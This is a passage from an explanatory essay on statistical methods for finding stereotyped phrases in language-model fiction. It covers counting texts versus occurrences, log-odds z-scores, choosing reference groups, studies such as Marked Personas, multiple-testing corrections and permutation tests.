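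Such large ratios are unstable because the phrases are so rare in human writing. If a phrase occurs 60 times in two million words by a model and once in 40 million words by people, the ratio is 1,200, but a second human occurrence would cut it to 600. The human texts that Paech and colleagues used for phrases also include books from Project Gutenberg, which are mostly old, so changes in writing style may explain part of the gap. "Heart hammered ribs" is still unlikely to be an ordinary phrase, but the order in which the list ranks its phrases is less reliable than its selection of them.

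A stock phrase can look like a stereotype. Gemma uses "voice trembling slightly" in all sorts of fiction, so the phrase could rank near the top in a set of stories only about women. A researcher who saw only those stories might conclude that the model writes women as timid, but it would take a comparison with stories about other people to show whether Gemma uses the phrase more for women.

Deleting known stock phrases before ranking only partly solves the problem, and the sources disagree on how well one list would work for every model. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* reports that a set of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", accounts for 88.3% of its stories, with little difference between four current models. Paech and colleagues found that overused phrases were similar within a model family but differed between families. Perhaps most models share a small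 core of stock phrases, and the rest are specific to each model.

Telling the model to avoid the phrases may not help either. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested a ban on overused character names in an experiment with 20 models and 44,782 stories. The models started overusing other names instead.

Deleting the phrases on a list of stock phrases could also remove evidence of bias. Models may well write "rich cultural heritage" far more often than people do, but in the invented corpus they also write it 12 times as often about group A as about group B. Marking stock phrases in the table is therefore safer than deleting them.

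### Occurrence counts and text counts

In AI Koditex, the seventh most frequent four-word sequence is "proti proti proti proti" ("against against against against"), with 1,017 occurrences. All of them come from one text, out of roughly 19,000 in the collection, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro broke down and kept repeating the word. Because four-word sequences overlap, 1,020 repetitions in a row are enough to produce that many occurrences.

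"Against against against against" is clearly not a description of a person. "Walks down to the river" is harder to rule out, because a model might associate it with a rural group. Its 40 occurrences suggest that the model uses the phrase habitually, but they all come from one text in which the model was stuck in a loop. If the six occurrences of "eyes like dark almonds" are in six different stories, ranking phrases by the number of texts that contain them would place it above "walks down to the river".

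A model can repeat a phrase many times without breaking down. Massaro also analysed a ChatGPT "memoir" of about 31,000 words, in which "as an AI" occurs 110 times. In an excerpt of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*, the most frequent three-word sequence, "he could not", occurs 22 times. If the memoir were part of a larger collection, it alone could put "as an AI" near the top of the collection's list of phrases.

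Dividing a phrase's occurrences by the number of texts that contain it is a quick way to spot such cases. The result is 40 for "walks down to the river" and would be 1 for the almond eyes. In Milička and colleagues' collections, loops tended to occur at temperature 0, while at temperature 1 the models were more likely to wander off topic. A study that uses temperature 0 to make its results repeatable should therefore check for loops with particular care.

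Counting the texts that contain a phrase doesn't show whether most of them come from one model. The most frequent four-word sequence in AI Koditex is "a to je to" ("and that is the"), at 346 occurrences per million words, compared with 15 for the top sequence in the human texts, "bez ohledu na to" ("regardless"). But 81% of the occurrences of "a to je to" come from one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it would be wrong to call the phrase typical of AI-generated Czech, even if it appeared in hundreds of that model's texts. A study that combines several models needs a separate count for each.

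Text counts also grow with the length of the texts, and they don't measure emphasis. A story that mentions a character's almond eyes five times probably leaves a stronger impression than one that mentions them once, but both add one to the count. Mozo Quesada and colleagues instead counted each named character once, however often the name appeared, so two characters called Elara in the same story counted twice. Phrase counts could work the same way. A story with two almond-eyed sisters would add two, and a story that repeatedly mentions one character's almond eyes would add one.

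Some standard software uses text counts for the opposite purpose. Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas give the usual formula for tf-idf, a common baseline for finding the key phrases of a document:

tf-idf = count in the document × log₂(number of documents / (1 + number of documents containing the phrase))

The formula gives high scores to phrases that are frequent in one document and rare in the others. In the looping story, "walks down to the river" scores 40 × log₂(500/2), or about 319. If 250 of the 500 stories contain "warm smile", the phrase scores about 1 in a story that uses it once. These scores help identify what makes a particular document distinctive, but they are a bad way to look for group-level bias, which by definition extends over many texts. A researcher who used them for that purpose would rank the looped phrase first.

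### When a model describes one group more uniformly

Take two more invented groups, C and D, and suppose that the stories about each refer to heritage 120 times. For group C, the model always writes "rich cultural heritage". For group D, it writes "rich cultural heritage", "deep cultural roots", "ancestral traditions" and "proud old customs" 30 times each. The theme is equally common for both groups, but the top count is 120 for C and 30 for D because the wording is more uniform for C. Someone comparing the lists would wrongly conclude that the model associates C with heritage four times as strongly as D. Counting the texts that contain each phrase wouldn't necessarily fix this, since all the occurrences could be in different stories.

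Mozo Quesada and colleagues' measure of how often names repeat can express the difference. It is the probability that two characters chosen at random have the same name:

Σ c(c − 1) / N(N − 1),

where c is the number of characters with a given name, the sum covers all the names and N is the total number of characters. Applied to the heritage phrases, the formula gives 1 for group C and 0.24 for group D.

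In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) found that a model described some groups more uniformly than others. They tested the version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT in July 2023, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. They asked it for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women in 13 formats, such as biographies and horror stories. They collected 500 texts for each combination of group and format, 52,000 in total. They then converted the texts into embeddings and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair about the same group in the same format.

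Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference from White Americans was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more similar than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. A random pair about women would be more similar than a random pair about men about 51% of the time.

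The two most similar stories about African American men both begin "In a world divided by prejudice", a kind of uniformity that would raise a phrase count. Texts about the three minority groups were more often about hardship, which explains part of their similarity. But they were still more alike than texts about White people when Lee and colleagues looked separately at texts about hardship and texts about other things.

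The overall race and gender results held up with six other ways of producing the embeddings, but all six used BERT or related models, which could share a tendency to treat texts about certain groups as similar. The effect of gender among Asian and White Americans changed direction depending on the embedding, so it is probably not worth interpreting. The label "White" may also have affected the results, as it did in DeepMind's tests of Gopher. Lee and colleagues think the label makes their estimate too low, since it should narrow the range of texts about White people.

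Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, measured sentence similarity in texts from six models and again found that texts about some groups were more alike than texts about others. They also tested whether this happens because models are more certain of the next word when writing about some groups. Greater certainty would make a model choose the same words more often, which would make its texts more alike and directly raise the counts of its most common phrases. They found very little evidence for this explanation, so the cause remains unclear.

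Both studies measured similarity, not phrase frequency. Two texts can have similar embeddings without sharing any phrases, so the results don't show how much uniformity inflates the top counts in a typical phrase study. A researcher can check for this inflation by merging phrases with the same meaning and ranking each group's phrases again. If C's lead over D then disappears, the difference was in the wording.

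That would still be worth reporting. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on variety in model output, treats uniformity as a failure when a model is supposed to represent people fairly, because it hides the variety within a group. Corvi and colleagues' definition of stereotyping also includes presenting a group's members as similar to one another. A model that uses the phrase "rich cultural heritage" for every member of group C may be stereotyping them in that sense, even if it mentions heritage just as often for group D.

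## Telling a common phrase from a group-specific one

A ranking of the most frequent phrases in stories about one group mostly shows how a model writes about anyone. In 2022, researchers at Microsoft and NVIDIA had their model Megatron-Turing NLG continue openings such as "The woman was regarded as" 800 times each, and collected the 100 most frequent adjectives for each gender. Almost 80 of the 100 adjectives appeared on both lists.

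"Beautiful" was the second most common adjective for women but did not appear on the men's list. The highest-ranked adjective that appeared only on the men's list was "top", in 51st place, ahead of "violent" in 53rd. The researchers printed the ten highest-ranked unshared adjectives for each gender, but warned that this hides how similar the full lists are.

Checking which words two top-100 lists share is a crude comparison. An adjective ranked second for women and 95th for men would count as shared, while one ranked 99th for women and 101st for men would count as specific to women. Comparing the words' counts avoids this problem, but the result depends heavily on the formula used to compare them.

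### Five formulas and one small corpus

Suppose a phrase occurs *a* times among the *n_A* phrases counted for group A, and *b* times among the *n_B* phrases counted for group B. The last column gives the results for "rich cultural heritage" in the invented corpus, where *a* is 120, *b* is 10, and *n_A* and *n_B* are both 10,000.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in A | a / n_A | 1.2% |
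| Difference in rates | a / n_A − b / n_B | 1.1 percentage points |
| Ratio | (a / n_A) ÷ (b / n_B) | 12 |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | log₂ [(a / n_A) ÷ ((a + b) / (n_A + n_B))] | 0.88 |
| Log-odds z-score | d ÷ standard error (below) | 7.6 |

Prevalence does not take group B into account, and the other four are measures of association. PMI is the logarithm of the ratio between group A's rate and the rate in all the texts together, including A's own. The ratio itself is called lift, but some researchers also use that name for the ratio between two groups' rates.

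Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, proposed the z-score for comparing the language of political opponents. It starts from the odds of a phrase, which are its count divided by the count of all other phrases. Adding 0.5 to each count avoids division by zero:

d = ln [(a + 0.5) / (n_A − a + 0.5)] − ln [(b + 0.5) / (n_B − b + 0.5)]

standard error = √[1 / (a + 0.5) + 1 / (b + 0.5)]

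The standard error estimates how much d would vary by chance if the model wrote a new set of stories. Dividing d by the standard error gives z, so z is large only when d is large compared with that variation.

These are the results for all five phrases, with 0.5 added for the ratio and the z-score:

| Phrase | A | B | Difference per 10,000 | Ratio | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "warm smile" | 300 | 290 | 10 | 1.03 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
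| "cultural heritage" | 150 | 14 | 136 | 10.4 | 0.87 | 8.6 |
| "rich cultural heritage" | 120 | 10 | 110 | 11.5 | 0.88 | 7.6 |
| "walks down to the river" | 40 | 2 | 38 | 16.2 | 0.93 | 4.3 |
| "eyes like dark almonds" | 6 | 0 | 6 | 13.0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

Three common rankings each put a different phrase first. "Warm smile" has the highest raw count, "eyes like dark almonds" the highest ratio and "rich cultural heritage" the highest z-score. This comparison excludes the sentence from the looping story and "cultural heritage", which mostly appears as part of "rich cultural heritage".

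The difference in rates favours phrases that are already common. "Warm smile" ranks above "almond eyes" on this measure because it has ten extra occurrences rather than six, even though ten is a small increase on 300.

Ratios and PMI favour rare phrases. With two groups of equal size, PMI can't exceed 1, and every phrase that never occurs for group B reaches that maximum, whether it occurs 600 times for group A or once. So a list sorted by PMI would begin with hundreds of phrases that occur only once. Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Menczer (2015) met this problem in *First Women, Second Sex*, which compares the opening summaries of Wikipedia biographies of women and men. They kept only words and two-word phrases that appear in at least 1% of the biographies of either gender, counting each once per biography.

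Graells-Garrido and colleagues found that "her husband" was the fourth most distinctive expression for women. That alone proves little, because "her" seldom refers to the subject of a man's biography, so the phrase would be distinctive of women even if men's biographies mentioned wives just as often. A fairer comparison would count "her husband" and "his wife" as the same phrase. The researchers do have other evidence, since the information boxes beside the articles name a spouse for 6.9% of the women and 1.6% of the men.

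The z-score avoids both extremes. For the phrase about almond eyes, d is 2.57, slightly more than the 2.45 for "rich cultural heritage", but the standard error is 1.47 instead of 0.32. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the zero for group B, because even one or two occurrences would change the ratio greatly. The resulting z of 1.75 is just below the usual cut-off of 1.96, so six occurrences against none are fairly weak evidence of a difference. This result does not show that the model treats the groups alike.

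The score of 4.3 for "walks down to the river" is misleading because the formula assumes that the 40 occurrences are independent, but they all come from one story. Counting the texts that contain the phrase, instead of its occurrences, would remove the error, as it would for any of these measures.

### What the prior adds

The 0.5 is a simple example of a prior, an assumption about how common a phrase is before anyone looks at the two groups. Monroe and colleagues' fuller method replaces it with a number specific to each phrase. That number, α, is the phrase's count in a background corpus of α₀ phrases:

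d = ln [(a + α) / (n_A + α₀ − a − α)] − ln [(b + α) / (n_B + α₀ − b − α)]

The standard error changes in the same way, with α in place of 0.5.

Suppose "old friend" also occurs six times for group A and never for group B. In a background corpus of 10,000 phrases, "old friend" occurs 50 times and "eyes like dark almonds" once. The z-score is then about 0.6 for "old friend" and 1.8 for "eyes like dark almonds", although both have the same counts in the two groups. The prior pulls both groups' estimated rates towards the background rate, so a gap of six counts for less when the phrase is common in the background corpus. Large differences still get high scores. If "rich cultural heritage" occurs 65 times in the same corpus, its score drops only from 7.6 to 6.6.

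In *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform*, Nakandala, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016) applied the method to words and two-word phrases in 71 million chat messages from the channels of 200 women and 200 men on Twitch, where people watch others play video games. They used the full dataset of more than a billion messages as the background corpus. Among popular channels, the expressions most typical of chat in women's channels were about the streamer's looks, while those most typical of chat in men's channels were about the game.

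Nakandala and colleagues also required a word to appear in at least 100 channels, including 20 run by women and 20 run by men. A similar rule for stories would remove "walks down to the river". But such a rule also excludes anything that people write only to women, and in the invented corpus it would remove the almond eyes, which never occur for group B. Requiring a minimum number of texts in either group would catch loops without excluding phrases specific to one group.

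### Marked Personas

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) brought the z-score to the study of how language models describe people, and many later studies copy its design. The term "marked" comes from linguistics, where the plural "cats" is marked because it has an ending that "cat" lacks. Social categories can be marked in a similar sense. American texts often mention that someone is Black but usually leave out that someone is White, as if White were the default.

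The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 15 groups, combining five racial or ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and White) with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary). The six prompts included "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." Each model answered every prompt 15 times for every group, which produced 2,700 descriptions, or personas.

Cheng and colleagues used White people and men as the unmarked reference groups for race and gender. For a combined group such as Asian women, they compared the group's personas with all the White personas and, separately, with all the male ones. They used the other personas as the background corpus and kept words with a z-score above 1.96 in both comparisons.

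Some of the distinctive words were:

| Group | Words |
|---|---|
| White | "blue", "fair", "blonde", "pale", "freckles" |
| Black | "strength", "community", "resilience", "coiled", "crown" |
| Asian | "almondshaped", "petite", "smooth", "silky", "delicate" |
| Middle Eastern | "headscarf", "religious", "traditional", "olive", "cultural" |
| Latine | "vibrant", "passionate", "family", "dancing", "proud" |
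| Nonbinary | "gender", "identity", "norms", "expectations" |

Two other methods picked out many of the same words. One was a classifier that identified a persona's group from its words with 96% accuracy for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5, even after the researchers had removed pronouns and explicit labels.

None of the words in the study's main table is negative according to a standard sentiment dictionary, but Cheng and colleagues argue that they can still do harm. "Petite" and "almond-shaped" repeat a long tradition of portraying Asian women as exotic and submissive. "Culture", "heritage" and "traditional" tie people to their ethnic group, while the words for White personas describe hair and eye colour.

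Cheng and colleagues' main example is "resilient", which, along with "resilience", appears mostly in personas of Black women and other women of colour. The word sounds like praise, but they cite research that links the "Strong Black Woman" ideal to psychological distress and poor health. They also argue that expecting people to be resilient makes their hardship seem normal. The counts support the claim that the models use the word mostly for certain women. The health research is about expectations placed on real women, and the study doesn't test whether reading AI-generated personas strengthens those expectations.

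A few distinctive words may come from attempts to reduce bias. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was distinctive only of women, and "leader" and "powerful" only of Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model to counter stereotypes, and they object that praising a group for a quality it supposedly lacks still singles it out. OpenAI hasn't published enough about its methods to confirm this.

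GPT-4's list for White personas also includes the easily overlooked words "or", "could", "might" and "vary". These probably come from statements that a White person's hair could be blond or brown. If so, the model was describing White people as varied and other groups as more uniform. That would fit Corvi and colleagues' definition of stereotyping, but deleting function words before counting would hide it.

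Other entries make sense only as part of a phrase. "Black" and "jet" are both on the Asian list, presumably because of jet-black hair. "Gravity" is on the list for Black women, and one of the personas has hair that forms a "gravity-defying halo". Counting phrases instead of single words would have made both uses obvious.

### Do the models stereotype more than people do?

Cheng and colleagues also compared the personas with texts from an earlier study, in which Black and White Americans described themselves, then imagined being of another race and described themselves again. The researchers calculated what share of the words in each text came from published lists of stereotypes about Black and White people. The share was higher in both models' personas than in the human texts.

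The human writers used a wider range of the listed words than the models, which used only positive-sounding ones such as "tall" and "athletic", and never "lazy", "violent" or "criminal". GPT-3.5 also used words from the Black list more often in White personas than in Black ones, because it described White men as tall and athletic too.

So the claim that models stereotype more than people depends on a word list that gave an absurd result for one of the two models. Cheng and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about such lists and give it as a reason to compare groups directly. They didn't repeat the human comparison with z-scores, so that comparison remains the weakest part of the study.

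### What later studies found

Both models are long out of date, but Lutz and colleagues also found marked words in five newer open models. They found far fewer when the prompt used surnames or an interview instead of a label, which suggests that some of the words in *Marked Personas* come from its direct prompts. Mentioning things that seem typically Asian is a natural way to follow an instruction to describe oneself "as an Asian woman".

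Cheng and colleagues also tried a less direct task, with 30 stories for each group. Apart from explicit labels, the only distinctive words for the unmarked groups were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop". Stories about Asian characters featured martial arts. "Determined", "dreams" and "worked hard" were typical of stories about marked groups, especially women of colour.

*LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (Ostrow and Lopez, 2025) extended the approach to seven groups, including nonbinary, bisexual and heterosexual people. Three of its five prompts follow *Marked Personas*, and the other two ask for a story or a description of a character. The study used GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2.

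The most frequent words for every group were generic, such as "eyes", "hair" and "village". To find words more specific to a group, Ostrow and Lopez divided each word's probability in texts about that group by its overall probability. They call the result an odds ratio, but it is a lift, because it divides probabilities rather than odds. For rare words the two are almost equal. The top words for nonbinary people included "gender", "expectations" and "challenges". In the texts, a nonbinary character "often felt misunderstood", and villagers condemned a bisexual character as a threat to their morals.

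Ostrow and Lopez conclude that the models portray hardship as central to minorities' lives, and the passages they quote support this. Some other top words look accidental. GPT-3.5's list for men starts with "dragon", and "mountains" is on its lists for both women and lesbians. With only 50 texts per group, a couple of fantasy stories could easily put "dragon" at the top of a list ranked by lift. Ranking by z-score would probably have moved it down.

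The method can also compare models instead of groups. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) had five open models post on a simulated social network while playing 43 different characters. They used log-odds to find the two-word phrases most typical of each model, such as "resonates deeply" for GLM-4-32B and "neon lights" for Magistral-Small. A classifier identified a post's model from its wording 92% of the time, but its character only 33% of the time (chance would be about 2% for characters). This is another reason to compare groups within one model at a time.

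### Compared with whom?

Every measure of association depends on the reference group. Suppose the invented corpus also has stories about a group E and stories from prompts that name no group. The phrase "rich cultural heritage" occurs 120 times per 10,000 phrases in the stories about group A, 130 times in those about group E, and 40 times in those from prompts that name no group.

| Reference | Rate per 10,000 | Ratio |
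|---|---|---|
| Group B | 10 | 12 |
| Group E | 130 | 0.9 |
| B and E combined, equal numbers of stories | 70 | 1.7 |
| B and E combined, nine B stories for each E story | 22 | 5.5 |
| No group named | 40 | 3 |

Depending on the reference group chosen, a researcher could truthfully report that the model associates group A with heritage 12 times as strongly as it does the reference group, or slightly less strongly. Combining all the other groups into one reference group is not a neutral choice either, because the result then depends on how many stories each of them contributes.

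*Marked Personas* compares each group with a dominant one, which suits its purpose of showing who is treated as a departure from the norm. But a word on one group's list may be just as typical of others. "Dark" is on the Asian, Middle Eastern and Latine lists, and "beautiful" is on those for Black, Middle Eastern and Latina women. The Latina list alone therefore doesn't show that the models single out Latina women as beautiful.

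Researchers also have to choose the dominant group in advance, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Their choice of White people fits American English but would be odd for stories in Swahili or Japanese. Even in English, naming the default group in a prompt can change how a model describes it. GPT-4's distinctive words for White personas include "privileges", much as DeepMind's Gopher wrote about racism when a prompt contained the word "White". Prompts that name no group avoid this effect, but a model may then write about characters from whichever group it treats as the default.

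The strictest option is to compare a group with each of the others separately and keep only the phrases that stand out in every comparison. This would justify calling a phrase specific to one group, but it would also discard any stereotype that two groups share. If a model described both Asian and Middle Eastern women as exotic, the word would appear on neither group's list.

### When the reference is the lowest group

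Pan and colleagues compare each group with whichever other group has the fewest texts containing the phrase, so the reference changes from phrase to phrase. To score a phrase for a group, they count the group's texts that contain it, subtract the count for the reference group, and divide the result by the group's total number of texts. They keep a phrase if its score is above zero and its frequency differs significantly between groups in a chi-squared test. They write that a high score means the phrase is much more frequent for the group "than for any other identity".

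With two groups, this is simply the difference in rates, so the results for gender are unaffected. With three or more, the interpretation is wrong. Take four groups with 100 texts each:

| Group | Texts with the phrase | Pan and colleagues' score | Minus the largest other count | Minus the mean of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| Q | 60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| R | 60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
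| S | 10 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.47 |

Group P scores 0.40, although the phrase is more common for both Q and R. The chi-squared test (here p is far below 0.001) doesn't help, because it shows only that the four counts differ somewhere. The phrase would count as associated with P, Q and R, when the obvious finding is that the model rarely uses it for S.

The same thing seems to happen in the published results. In stories about law and policy, "anxious" is one of the three strongest racial associations for both White and Asian characters. In single-character stories about art and leisure, "nostalgic" is on both groups' lists. At most one group can use a phrase more than every other group does, so at least one entry in each pair doesn't mean what Pan and colleagues say it means.

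This also makes their totals hard to compare. A phrase can count for only one of the two genders, but for up to three of the four races or religions. That may partly explain why they found more than twice as many associations for each race as for either gender.

Subtracting the largest count among the other groups would match their description, and no group in the example would have a positive score. Subtracting the mean is less strict and shows that S is the unusual group, if the researcher also checks negative scores. The stories are public, so recalculating the scores either way should be fairly easy.

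### Should a study report prevalence or association?

Psychologists studying stereotypes faced a similar choice. Early surveys mostly asked people to pick the traits most typical of a group, which is close to measuring prevalence. In 1978, McCauley and Stitt proposed the diagnostic ratio, which is the percentage of a group that someone believes to have a trait, divided by the percentage of all people they believe to have it. If someone thinks that 90% of Germans and 90% of all people love their children, the ratio is 1 and the belief isn't a stereotype of Germans. If they think that 20% of Germans are obsessed with punctuality, compared with 5% of all people, the ratio is 4, and the belief counts as a stereotype even though they think most Germans don't have the trait.

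The diagnostic ratio, which has the same form as lift, supports ranking phrases by their association with a group rather than by prevalence. A list sorted by prevalence is dominated by phrases common to many groups, such as those about eyes, hair and warm smiles, which obscure the phrases that set one group apart.

A ratio of percentages can make the same gap look small or large, depending on whether one counts the texts that use a phrase or the texts that don't. Suppose 95% of stories about group A call the hero kind, compared with 80% for group B. The ratio is only about 1.2. But 5% of the stories about group A and 20% of those about group B don't call the hero kind, which is a fourfold difference. The odds of the hero being called kind are 19 to 1 for group A and 4 to 1 for group B, and they differ by a factor of 4.75 whichever way one counts. This is a good reason to prefer odds when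 a phrase appears in most of the texts.

The strongest argument against relying on association is that it can't detect an insult that a model applies to everyone. Suppose a model calls the hero a "simple villager" in 200 of 500 stories about Kenyans, and just as often in stories about Peruvians and Vietnamese. When these three groups are compared with each other, the phrase has a ratio of 1 and a z-score of 0. Adding German stories to the comparison might expose the pattern. But if the model also calls women "hysterical" equally often in stories about every nationality, a list of common phrases would show it and no comparison between nationalities would.

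Prevalence also better reflects what readers experience. Someone who asks for one story about group A has a good chance of seeing a phrase that occurs in 40% of the stories, but will almost certainly not see "almond eyes", which occurs in at most about 1%.

*Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) provides evidence that prevalence matters for whole themes as well as single phrases. It separates a stereotype's direction (whether a group seems warm or cold, competent or incompetent) from its representativeness (how much of the description is about that theme). Americans rate nurses and doctors as about equally warm and competent, but when they describe them freely, they mostly use words about warmth for nurses and competence for doctors.

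Nicolas and Caliskan asked GPT-3.5 to list characteristics of many social groups and found the same separation between how often a theme came up and its direction, meaning whether the words were favourable. Direction accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how much the lists were about warmth, and 6% for competence. For example, the model's words about the warmth of Christians and Hindus were about equally positive, but warmth took up much more of the list for Christians. Direction also mattered more when the theme was prominent. The model's overall rating of a group depended on whether the competence words were favourable if competence came up often for that group, but there was no significant link if it seldom came up.

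A test that checks only whether descriptions are positive or negative would miss such a difference. A ranking of individual phrases would also miss it if the model varied its wording. Adding up the phrases for each theme gives the theme's prevalence, and comparing the totals between groups gives its association with each group.

A study can report both measures in the same table. Graells-Garrido and colleagues rank expressions by association but also give the share of biographies that contain each one. Their table ranks "first woman" sixth among the expressions most typical of women and shows that it appears in only 1.9% of their biographies. If UNESCO had printed figures like these beside its word clouds, TechCentral.ie could have checked whether "treasure" and "sea" dominated the stories about boys.

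## Thresholds, sample size and chance findings

A published table of phrases leaves out nearly everything the program counted and keeps only the phrases that meet a threshold. Researchers may require a minimum count, report only the top k phrases, or keep those with a z-score of at least 1.96 or a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model treated both groups alike. Researchers may also set a minimum effect, such as a ratio of at least 2 between the groups.

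Applied to the invented corpus, the cut-offs have these results:

| Cut-off | Phrases it removes |
|---|---|
| At least 10 occurrences for group A | "eyes like dark almonds" |
| Three most frequent phrases for group A | "walks down to the river", "eyes like dark almonds" |
| z-score of at least 1.96 | "warm smile", "eyes like dark almonds" |
| p below 0.05 in Fisher's exact test | "warm smile" |
| Ratio of at least 2 | "warm smile" |

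Whether the phrase about almond eyes counts as significant depends on which of two rules is used, even though their thresholds, a z-score of 1.96 and a p-value of 0.05, correspond to each other. The phrase's z-score of 1.75 is an approximation, and it gives a p-value of 0.08. Fisher's exact test calculates the probability directly. If the model treats the groups alike, each of the six occurrences is equally likely to be in either group, so the chance that all six are in the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03.

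The sentence from the looping story passes every rule except the top three, and a top-four list would include it.

### Testing 5,000 phrases at once

If a model uses a phrase equally often for two groups, the phrase still has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. A researcher who tests 5,000 such phrases can expect about 250 to pass this threshold, roughly 125 for each group. The number may be lower because many phrases are too rare to pass. For example, a phrase that appears five times for one group and never for the other has a p-value of 0.06 in Fisher's test. Still, anyone who reads 100 phrases that passed by chance for a group will probably find a few that look like stereotypes.

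The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For 5,000 phrases, p has to be below 0.00001, or a z-score of about 4.4. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported phrases. The program sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/5,000, the next with 0.05 × 2/5,000 and so on. It then reports every phrase up to the last one that passes.

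The looping phrase has a z-score of 4.3 and a p-value of about 0.00002, so it narrowly fails the Bonferroni correction. If only the two heritage phrases have smaller p-values, its Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off is 0.00003, and it passes. With Fisher's test it would easily pass both corrections, but neither correction can fix a wrong p-value.

The choice of correction can greatly change how many results a test flags. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) applies several methods to the same audit data to find combinations of attributes that a model treats unusually. One test flagged between 52 and 185 combinations with the Holm correction, a slightly more powerful version of Bonferroni, and between 184 and 423 with Benjamini–Hochberg. The paper's own test also flagged 74% of the Holm results but only 34% of the Benjamini–Hochberg results.

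Strict corrections also miss real effects. In one of the paper's simulations, with five artificial effects planted in the data, a Bonferroni-corrected test detected 2% of the smallest effects and 88% of those five times as large. A phrase that fails a correction may therefore still reflect a real difference. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which tested models' decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, found that none of its 36 planned comparisons survived correction. One small difference in ratings had a confidence interval just above zero (0.002 to 0.092 points), and the paper reports it as not meeting the correction threshold rather than as zero. The almond eyes result could fairly be reported the same way.

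Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all the words in a single comparison, but not across its nine subject areas, models or other measures, so it treats patterns across subject areas as descriptive. If a study produced 100 separately corrected lists and no real differences existed, up to about five lists would still contain at least one phrase.

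### When a large sample makes a small difference significant

If each group's rate stays the same, the z-score grows roughly with the square root of the number of stories. "Warm smile", with counts of 300 and 290, has a z-score of only 0.4. With 25 times as many stories, the counts would be 7,500 and 7,250, and the z-score would be 2.1. The difference would be significant, although the model would still use the phrase only about 3% more often for group A.

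In a very large study, a difference in how often a phrase is used for two groups may be statistically significant but too small for any reader to notice. Requiring a minimum ratio between the two frequencies removes such phrases, but it doesn't protect against chance, because rare phrases can easily have high ratios. A minimum ratio and a significance threshold therefore work best together.

Generating more text doesn't always add a proportional amount of evidence. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has about two billion data points, but many of them are scores for the same entity in different prompts. It averages each entity's scores before testing, so its sample size is the number of entities rather than the number of model responses.

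### Forty occurrences in one story

The z-score for a phrase has the same weakness when it treats every occurrence as separate evidence. A story that has used a phrase once is more likely to use it again. Ahmed, Sheridan and colleagues (2026), in *Common TF-IDF Variants Arise as Key Components in the Test Statistic*, call this word burstiness. They compare the usual binomial model, which assumes that a word has the same probability throughout a collection, with a beta-binomial model, which gives each document its own probability, so a word can be frequent in a few documents and absent from the rest.

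The looping phrase is an extreme case. If the researcher counts stories instead of occurrences, its z-score drops from 4.3 to 0 if its two occurrences for group B are in the same story, or to −0.5 if they are in different stories.

In human writing, a single text can also make a word look typical of a group. Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, compared British fiction by men and women. The name "Matilda" occurs 408 times in the men's texts and 169 times in the women's. The chi-squared test, which treats every word as independent, gives a p-value below 0.0001. But all 408 occurrences come from one text, and a test that resamples whole texts gives a p-value of 0.78.

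To see how often this kind of error happens, Lijffijt and colleagues randomly split 400 texts in half 500 times. Any difference between the halves was due to chance, so about 5% of the p-values for each word should have been below 0.05, 10% below 0.1 and so on. The chi-squared test's p-values clearly departed from this pattern for 57.6% of the 3,302 words tested. The p-values from tests that compared whole texts did so for only 3.6% to 4.8% of the words, all of them infrequent and unevenly distributed. When the researchers shuffled individual words instead of texts, the chi-squared test no longer gave p-values that were too low, so the clustering of words within texts caused the problem.

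The false findings can look meaningful. Among very common words, the chi-squared test identified "back", "down", "out" and "up" as typical of male authors, but none of the four differences was significant when the researchers resampled whole texts and corrected for multiple tests. Someone who saw only the chi-squared result could easily have built a theory about men and spatial description on it.

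### Shuffling and resampling whole stories

A permutation test avoids the assumption that occurrences are independent. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, describes a version that moves whole texts between groups. For the invented corpus, it would work like this:

1. Calculate the difference between the groups for every phrase.
2. Put all 1,000 stories together and randomly label 500 of them A and 500 B, keeping each story intact.
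3. Calculate the differences again.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times.
5. For each phrase, find the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the original one.

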